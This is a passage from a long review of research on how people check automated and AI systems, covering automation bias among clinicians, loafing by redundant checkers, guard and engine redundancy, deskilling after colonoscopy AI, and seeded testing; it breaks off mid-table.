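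If the three unaltered recommendations helped both groups equally, the physicians given errors scored about 28 points lower than the other group on each affected case. Some of this gap may reflect the correct advice that only the other group received, rather than harm from the errors. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating of the recommendation's accuracy with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the scores of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points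 higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The overall score does not show whether physicians rejected more of the wrong advice or made better use of the correct advice. The lights also did more than direct attention, because they gave physicians the ratings of three other models. The planted errors may have been easy for these models to detect. Other models are more likely to share ChatGPT's own errors than planted ones, as the studies of correlated errors found, so a light based on their ratings could wrongly turn green.

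### Evidence that people collect themselves

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would discover from the results of treating patients that an AI was wrong. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups.

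The doctors treated 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at an average of 70 for the labelled patients and 51 for the others, although the right answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. These doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47.

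By following the labels, the doctors collected less of the evidence that could have shown the labels were wrong. A doctor who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to show how many recover without the drug. The ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70, and 70% of treated patients recovered, so the doctors may have judged the drug by how many treated patients got better, without allowing for those who would have recovered anyway.

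Part of this error has little to do with AI, since Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier experiment that did not attribute the labels to an AI. They concede that following the labels could be reasonable for doctors who knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that someone had validated the system.

### Overruling a correct machine

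People also reject machines that are right. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 endoscopists watch videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Each endoscopist assessed the videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. The published counts make it possible to compare the two kinds of mistake:

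| Endoscopist's answer without the AI | AI's answer | Decisions | Wrong answers with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 11 (2%) |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 20 (29%) |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 154 (64%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 79 (94%) |

Wrong advice from the AI led endoscopists to abandon 20 correct answers. They gave a wrong answer in 165 decisions where the AI was right, and in 154 of these they had also been wrong without it. They were wrong in 31% of decisions without the AI and 26% with it. They would have been wrong in 15% if they had always followed it.

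In interviews, the endoscopists often couldn't explain why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". Some may not have rejected it deliberately. The highlighting was sometimes unsteady, and 82% of successful corrections came when it stayed on the screen continuously.

Dermatologists responded similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020). They kept a wrong diagnosis 54% of the time when the AI had the right one, and 99% of the time when the AI was also wrong. People therefore need evidence from another source to correct an error they share with the machine.

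Küper and colleagues studied 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 7. The drop may be larger partly because they were right 63% of the time unaided, so they had more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. If their unaided accuracy was the same on the images with correct advice as on those with wrong advice, they gave up about 11% of their correct answers after wrong advice and corrected about 8% of their wrong ones after correct advice.

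An essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, argues that an AI that consistently does better than people alone will also do better than people and AI together. The first block of the heart-sound test fits this argument, because participants reached 81% accuracy with an AI that was right 90% of the time. But in the last block, they reached 58% with an AI that was always wrong. If an AI always performed at one of these two levels, involving these participants would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was at the lower level more than about 13% of the time. A hospital with a reliable AI might still want their involvement if a failure could harm many patients before anyone noticed, although it would add errors when the AI was working normally.

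*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that when a person and an AI rely on some of the same evidence, ignoring the overlap can make the person's decisions worse than they would have been without the AI. Suppose a physician starts at even odds of a tumour, and an X-ray raises them to 3 to 1. The patient's history, which the AI has not seen, lowers the odds by a factor of five, to 3 to 5 (a 38% chance). If the AI analyses the same X-ray and reports a tumour for the same reasons, its report adds no new evidence. A physician who treats the report as new evidence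 counts the X-ray twice, tripling the odds again to 9 to 5 (a 64% chance).

Trust in the AI and awareness of overlap are therefore separate problems, and *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models them as such. Persuading this physician to trust the AI more would make the double-counting worse.

### Not looking, doubting and deferring

People who follow a wrong machine despite having good evidence may not have looked at that evidence. They may have looked at it but doubted their own reading, or they may have decided, reasonably, that the machine was more likely to be right. Researchers often call all of these automation bias, but they have different remedies:

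| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| People do not look properly | They spend less time on the evidence, and do better if they must judge it first | Record a judgment before showing the machine's output |
| People look but doubt their own reading | Their first answers are good, but they change them after a disagreement | Keep the first answer and have someone else settle the disagreement |
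| People defer to a source that is usually better | They follow the machine less once they learn that its accuracy has dropped | Measure the machine's current accuracy and report changes |

Failing to examine the evidence cannot explain the results of the heart-sound participants who judged first, because they had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and their first answers stayed accurate. This failure may explain more of the errors with the mammography aid. Alberdi and colleagues thought that some readers had stopped searching early when the aid showed no marks. But they also had reason to believe that others had noticed a suspicious area and then reinterpreted it as harmless because the aid had not marked it. Recording a judgment first might have helped the readers who stopped searching, but the others could still have changed their minds.

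The same person may follow a machine in one case because it pointed out something they had overlooked, and in another because they trust it more than themselves. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed how suspicious they rated the image, the reasons were split fairly evenly between these two and unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more.

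If doubt is the problem, people who know the subject better should be better at resisting wrong advice, and several experiments found that they are. The most experienced readers of brain scans ignored the false marks, and in Xu's study medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) found that only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with an AI's wrong diagnosis of a skin lesion, but those who knew some dermatology did better. However, Roser's experts were more likely than other endoscopists to abandon a correct answer when the AI agreed with it, though this happened only 11 times in all. Simply making people more confident could therefore lead them to reject correct advice instead of accepting wrong advice.

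How much people say they trust a machine is a poor predictor of what they will do. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants, mostly nurses, trusted an AI's wrong recommendations less than its correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

A better remedy for doubt is to have a second person help settle the disagreement. In the heart-sound test, participants' first answers contained the information needed to contradict the AI, but participants discarded it when they revised their answers. If a hospital had kept the first answers and sent each disagreement to another physician, that physician could have upheld the correct ones. The second physician would need to hear the recording before learning which answer came from the AI, since the screening studies suggest that arbitrators may otherwise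 favour a colleague's answer.

Deferring can be the right policy even when it produces some errors. In an earlier trial that Alberdi's readers had taken part in, two-thirds of the mammograms came from healthy women. Among the mammograms that the aid left unmarked, 75% to 92% did, depending on the set, so the absence of marks was evidence that a woman was healthy. In the new set, a third of the unmarked mammograms showed cancer, and relying on the absence of marks, which had been reasonable before, now misled the readers.

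Deference of this kind should increase when people think the machine is more reliable. But in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, doctors who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely. However, they gave those ratings after the experiment, and a single question may have measured their beliefs poorly. General warnings that an AI can be wrong are of limited use to someone who defers for good reasons, because they do not identify the cases in which it is wrong. That may be why the training course in Pakistan did not protect physicians.

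Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect a failing system. A hospital can count disagreements with the AI across many physicians. If an AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, a physician who is right 80% of the time should expect disagreements to rise from about three in ten recordings to about four, which could easily be chance. If 24 such physicians each read ten recordings, the hospital should expect a rise from about 62 disagreements to about 106, which would be hard to miss. To collect these counts, the hospital would need physicians to record a judgment before they see the AI's answer. This form of cognitive forcing could therefore help a hospital detect a failing AI even if individual physicians went on changing their answers after seeing the AI's.

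## When adding checkers makes each one less careful

The physicians in the heart-sound test gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. People can also become less careful without seeing anyone else's answer, because they know that someone else has checked or will check the same thing. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews evidence that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner performs well, and when both do identical work. Safety checks often meet all three conditions.

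Deferring to an answer and loafing need different remedies. Hiding the first checker's answer from the second prevents the second from deferring to it, but the second may still loaf. The first checker may loaf too, expecting the second to catch any mistakes.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board people uncovered and how long they took. Twenty-two participants worked alone. The other 20 received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot arm was real, but the researchers had prepared its marks, which covered every defect in the first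 240 images and missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, a miss rate of about 15%, while people working after the robot found 3.3, a miss rate of about 34%. Yet both groups uncovered around nine-tenths of each image, spent about the same time on it and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept moving the square but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, a supervisor who measured only inspection time would not notice the problem.

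The experiment does not establish that loafing was the cause. Participants who had learned to trust the robot may instead have deferred to it when it left a board unmarked. They had also gone through 240 images without meeting a defect the robot had missed, while the others had been finding defects throughout, and people tend to overlook things they rarely find. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because the students had signed up for either a robot study or an inspection study.

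Even with the lapse in attention, the combination worked well. The robot missed five of the set's 96 defects. Assuming participants left its correct marks in place, they and the robot together missed an average of 1.7 defects, or about 1.8%, compared with about 20% for people working alone. If participants had been as careful as people working alone, the combination would have missed about 0.8%.

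### Pairs of people

In Cymek's earlier study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who monitored an automated chemical plant with a partner made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. A pair together did no better than one person alone. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also reports that people loafed less when they expected individual feedback.

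Cymek and Manzey (2022) then studied participants who checked one after the other while also doing two other tasks. Neither person loafed when the second could not see the first one's verdicts, but the second checked much less when they could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than individuals.

Cymek repeated this comparison in 2024 without the extra tasks. Participants searched noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. In one experiment, the second inspector saw no marks from the first. In the other, the second inspector saw marks that the researchers had prepared, which were correct for three-quarters of the images and then stopped, leaving nine letters unmarked. The table gives the share of letters found, counting only those nine in the second experiment:

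| Who inspected | First inspector's marks hidden | First inspector's marks shown |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 40% | 36% |
| First of two | 50% | 44% |
| Second of two | 46% | 34% |
| Both together | 71% | 67% |

The differences between individuals could be due to chance, but the advantage of pairs was clear in both experiments. Two people who each found 40% would together find about 64% if their errors were independent, so knowing about each other did not lower the detection rate of the pairs with hidden marks. Pairs also raised more false alarms than individuals, though false alarms were rare.

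When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9). They were not significantly faster than people working alone, who took 7.6 seconds. Some of the gap may therefore come from first inspectors taking extra care because a colleague would see their work. The sudden absence of marks may also have alerted the second inspectors. In ordinary work, a colleague who misses one item will often have marked others, so a missing mark would be harder to notice.

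These experiments had only about 20 people in each group, so they could have missed a moderate amount of loafing. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found no difference in performance when people packed gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot. *Idle Minds* reports that the effect of an AI teammate on loafing varied with the conditions.

### How much care two people can lose

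Suppose one person working alone misses 10% of problems. If two people each keep that rate and their errors are independent, they will jointly miss 1%. If both become less careful and each misses 20%, they will jointly miss 4%, which is still less than the 10% one careful person would miss. The pair loses its advantage only when each person misses about 32%, because 32% of 32% is about 10%.

The break-even rate is the square root of the miss rate of one person working alone:

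| One person alone misses | Two equally careful people miss | Break-even miss rate for each | Fall in problems each finds at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 32% | 24% |
| 30% | 9% | 55% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 71% | 41% |

A checker whose miss rate rises from 10% to 32% finds about a quarter fewer problems, roughly the drop in Cymek's 2018 experiment. When checkers are very good, a fairly small decline in what each one finds can therefore cancel the benefit of adding a second person.

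When checkers are less accurate, adding a second one should still help somewhat despite the same drop. If one person alone finds 60% of failures and loafing reduces this to 45% each in a pair, two people with independent errors will still find about 70% between them. If such a pair did no better than one person alone, they would probably also be missing the same failures.

With such overlap, much less loafing can cancel the benefit of a second checker. If each person misses 20% of problems, and the second misses half of those the first missed, the pair misses 10%, the same as one careful person. Independent checkers would miss 4%, so the covariance between the pair's errors adds six percentage points. An overlap of half is plausible, since the human in the earlier example of easy and hard problems missed 45% of those the machine missed.

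If only the second person checks less carefully, the pair misses no more than the first person would alone, as long as the organisation acts on a report from either. The pair misses more than one careful person would only if the first check is also less accurate. A detection model's accuracy does not depend on whether someone will review its output, but managers may accept a less accurate model because they expect the reviewer to catch its mistakes.

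### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before giving it. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the correct patient, drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's result, and then the two compare results. In a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows something about the first nurse's result.

Independent checks are rare in practice. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In the rest, the second nurse knew something about the first nurse's answer, and these primed checks did not significantly reduce errors.

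A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking prevents more medication errors or harm than single-checking. Of its three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. This does not establish that independent checks fail, because most comparative studies, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, did not define independence or measure whether nurses achieved it. In that study, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses.

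Loafing is only one possible reason for weak checks. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms or a lack of available colleagues. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior nurse's work. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff performed a median of only one of the seven steps in a double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did.

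*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how primed checks developed on children's wards. The hospital required two nurses to sign for each medicine, and a quick confirmation was enough to get the second signature. Some nurses thought a full check was unnecessary for a familiar patient and drug. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". But if both nurses had overlooked a wrong dose on Wednesday, this reasoning would let the error continue. Similarly, if a law required two people to confirm a match, the second person could sign without judging the match independently.

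### Whether more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. One of the extra guards might secretly work for the attackers and disable the whole force, which would be a common-cause failure. Guards might also leave the work to one another, which Sagan calls social shirking. People who feel better protected may also take greater risks, which he calls overcompensation.

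*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) uses an imaginary aircraft to explain how an extra component can do harm. The aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With four engines instead of two, the chance of losing them all is tiny, but the chance of an explosion is higher. The total risk of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. Boeing argued for the same reason that its 777, whose engines fail far less often, was safer with two.

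Downer also describes a possible case of overcompensation. NASA knew that the seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets were unreliable, but trusted the design partly because each seal had a backup. In January 1986, both seals in one joint failed and the shuttle Challenger was destroyed.

Shirking is harder to demonstrate from accidents. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, despite reviews by more than 100 people. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made each one less thorough. But the reviewers may also have relied on the same drawings, in which case even careful ones could have missed the error.

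Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the effect of shirking depends on how quickly each guard's effectiveness falls. Sagan's illustration began with one guard who is 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each colleague added. Bunn compared this with guards who keep 85% or 95% of their effectiveness each time the force grows by one. If their failures are independent, the whole force is this effective:

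| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85% per added guard | Each keeps 95% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version gives its best result with two guards and collapses at six. In the middle version, the result peaks at about five guards and then declines slowly, to 85% at ten. Bunn thought a sudden collapse implausible because many sites employ large guard forces, although managers could be wrong about how many guards they need. He also suggested that extra guards could make each one more effective, since guards may run away if they expect to lose a fight.

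No public data showed which version was closest to reality. Bunn proposed collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers test a site's defences. But guards who know they are in an exercise may shirk less than usual, so these data could underestimate the problem.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Common-cause failures could make a larger guard force less secure. Shirking wasted some of the added guards' effort and worsened the harm from common-cause failures. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. The model is simplified, but its results agree with the arithmetic for two checkers, in which moderate loafing reduces the benefit of the second checker and shared errors can eliminate it.

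Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, regard redundancy as one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. In one of their examples, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. They prefer to remove the opportunity for error where possible, for example with connectors that fit only the right socket. Such a connector works however careless people become, but it prevents only the errors its designers anticipated.

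Aviation provides the best evidence for keeping redundant parts and separating them from each other. The same maintenance staff worked on all three engines of one Lockheed L-1011 and left the sealing rings off each engine's oil lines, which caused several engines to fail. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. US rules also require engine casings to contain broken fan blades, so that one failing engine is less likely to damage another.

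According to Downer, aircraft that depend heavily on redundancy are generally as safe as regulators predict. But he says those predictions are accurate mainly because regulators have long experience with earlier aircraft, which new designs have to resemble closely. A hospital or power plant that adds a human reviewer to a new machine-learning system has no comparable history for predicting how often both will fail.

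## Keeping the human check able to work, and testing it

An operator who can check a machine well today may not be able to in a few years, because skills fade without use. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in process plants and cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails. The operator then no longer practises the work. But takeovers usually happen when the process is already behaving abnormally, so they require more skill than normal operation.

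Operators who stop practising lose understanding as well as manual skill, because people recall best what they use often and build this knowledge by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Watching the machine doesn't replace this practice. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, and an operator required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

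Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual control on night shifts unless managers were present.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

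*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss in doctors who examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software, 795 from about the three months before it arrived and 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

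The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. On days when the software was running, the share was 25.3%, no better than before the software was introduced.

Other changes could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The doctors may also have rushed more, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which might be regression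 to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would not explain why the rate fell at all four centres, unless the whole first period was unusually good.

Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues discount ordinary drift over time as an explanation, arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when software was marking growths, a habit that might persist on days without the software.

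Later evidence points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
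|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using software on other days, so the effect may disappear once the software is removed. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Some loss is still possible, since their confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

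Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that installed software in half of its examination rooms, so doctors continued to work both with and without it, as in Poland. Detection without the software did not decline over three years. Ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss, but the result makes it harder to treat the Polish drop as a general consequence of using AI. Budzyń and colleagues, in a published reply to letters about their own study, called that study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

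One of those letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), argued that doctors who leave part of a task to a reliable tool may put the attention they save to good use elsewhere. It called this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or misleading. Detection software may well be worth keeping. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which the software raised adenoma detection for doctors at every skill level.

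### What pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, and simulators make it possible to test them without it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Even so, the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact.

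The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles. None of the 16 still practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. When they had to, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of about 4,700 feet. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for failed instruments and then made instruments fail, to test whether the pilots would notice. Macnamara and colleagues (2024) review the experiment in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* and report that the pilots had trouble recognising and handling these failures.

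Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. But their results match those of a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills much better than their memory for procedures. In the Casner study, pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks, which suggests that following the machine's work closely may help preserve the ability to check it.

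Manual skill can fade as well. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) reports that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for their licence when they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation.

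Checking a diagnosis or a bearing alarm is more like recognising a failed instrument than like steering, so it is probably one of the skills that fade faster. Long experience alone is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer can still do it unaided.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker backup

An organisation might let these skills fade even if it understood the danger. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, an organisation decides how much verification capacity to maintain, meaning people's ability to detect a specified error without the automated aid, given that practice and training cost money and missed errors do harm.

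The model starts by adding up evidence. A reviewer's ability to tell faulty work from sound work is measured by d′, the distance between the two in units of the random noise in the evidence. The square of d′ is a sum:

d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + checker's evidence

If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, the share of errors it detects is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each further unit of evidence then adds less than the one before. Reviewers whose skill and baseline evidence let them detect 50% of errors on their own would detect 61% with one more unit of skill. If they also have a good automated checker, the same unit raises detection only from 91% to 93%, and with an excellent checker, from 99.6% to 99.7%.

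Skill also wears off, by 15% per period in Gan and Gan's illustration, so the organisation has to keep paying for it. It compares that cost with the errors the skill would prevent, now and in later periods when the checker might be out of action. As the checker improves, skill prevents fewer errors on ordinary days, and the organisation buys less of it. The table compares three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker, after a long period in which it has worked:

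| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for the organisation with the weakest. But when the checker fails, its people catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the other organisation and the roughly 13% that untrained people would catch. The gap between the two organisations narrows to 6 points within ten periods because the one with the best checker starts retraining at once.

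In this model, each organisation bears the full harm of its missed errors and foresees that skills will fade. Averaged over working and failed periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. Buying the better checker is therefore the right decision if only the average matters, but a poor one for an organisation that must be able to cope when the checker fails.

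Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any real workplace. The general result also depends on several assumptions:

- The human's evidence and the checker's are independent. If both tend to make the same errors, adding their evidence together overstates what they can do.
- People know when the checker has failed. The model does not cover a checker that quietly gets worse while people go on trusting it.
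- Skill adds less when the checker is better. This can fail if the organisation tolerates false alarms on less than about 2.3% of sound work and detects fewer than half of the errors, because more evidence of either kind then becomes more valuable. It can also fail if it takes an expert to interpret the checker's output.
- Lost practice really does reduce skill. If training replaces it cheaply, or if working with the checker teaches people as much as working alone, a better checker need not leave a weaker backup.

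The colonoscopy results bear on the last assumption, and they are mixed.

The model also suggests some remedies. An organisation could require, for example, that its people always be able to detect at least half of the errors unaided. In the illustration, this would add nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. When the checker fails, the organisation can also send more of the doubtful work for further review. Accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% would immediately raise the least practised organisation's detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%.

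A plan to retrain people after a failure gives no protection until the training takes effect. If retraining takes four periods and people lose 10% of their skill in each, the last decision before it takes effect comes after three losses. To have enough skill left for that decision, the organisation needs 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required amount on the day of the failure.

### Rules that require practice

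Some industries already set minimum amounts of practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

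The reactor rule requires 56 to 60 hours in the job each quarter, while a pilot may complete three takeoffs and landings in only a few days. Neither figure directly measures whether someone can detect a fault, because an operator could spend seven quiet shifts watching automatic equipment and a pilot could make three normal landings with every instrument working. Reactor operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. The test and the practice are closer to what a reviewer of machine-learning output would need.

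Rules can also allow for how fast different skills fade. Casner and colleagues explain that US pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments, which demands more thinking.

Encouraging practice achieves less if nobody measures it. In 2013 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also seeks a balance between automation and manual skill, but its recommendations are not mandatory. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* calls EASA's updated June 2025 bulletin cautious because it advises a risk assessment where manual flying is involved.

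Medicine has few comparable rules. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes that clinicians who use AI should do a minimum amount of work without it, and names the British screening programme for diabetic eye disease as one of the few that regularly test their human graders. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI off and to audit performance separately with and without it.

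Switching off a useful AI could harm the patients seen that day. Where the work allows two looks, a hospital can instead have the doctor record a judgment before the AI's output appears. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the doctor practises on every case. In the heart-sound experiment, these first judgments stayed accurate even though participants later abandoned many of them. But they are not quite the same as unaided work, because people may search less carefully when they know help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected AI support. A hospital would therefore still need some tests without any AI help to follow.

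### Testing with planted threats

Seeded tests, which count how many planted errors people catch, measure what people can detect more directly than hours of practice do. Airports run such tests during normal work, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial, so screeners also learn from each test.

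If the scanner also runs a detection model that marks suspicious objects, the airport needs to know how well the screeners and the model each do alone, and what happens when they work together. That takes four kinds of trial. Each must include clean bags so that testers can count false alarms, because otherwise a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score.

| Trial | What the screener sees | What it measures |
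|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | The bag, with no output from the model | Verification capacity |
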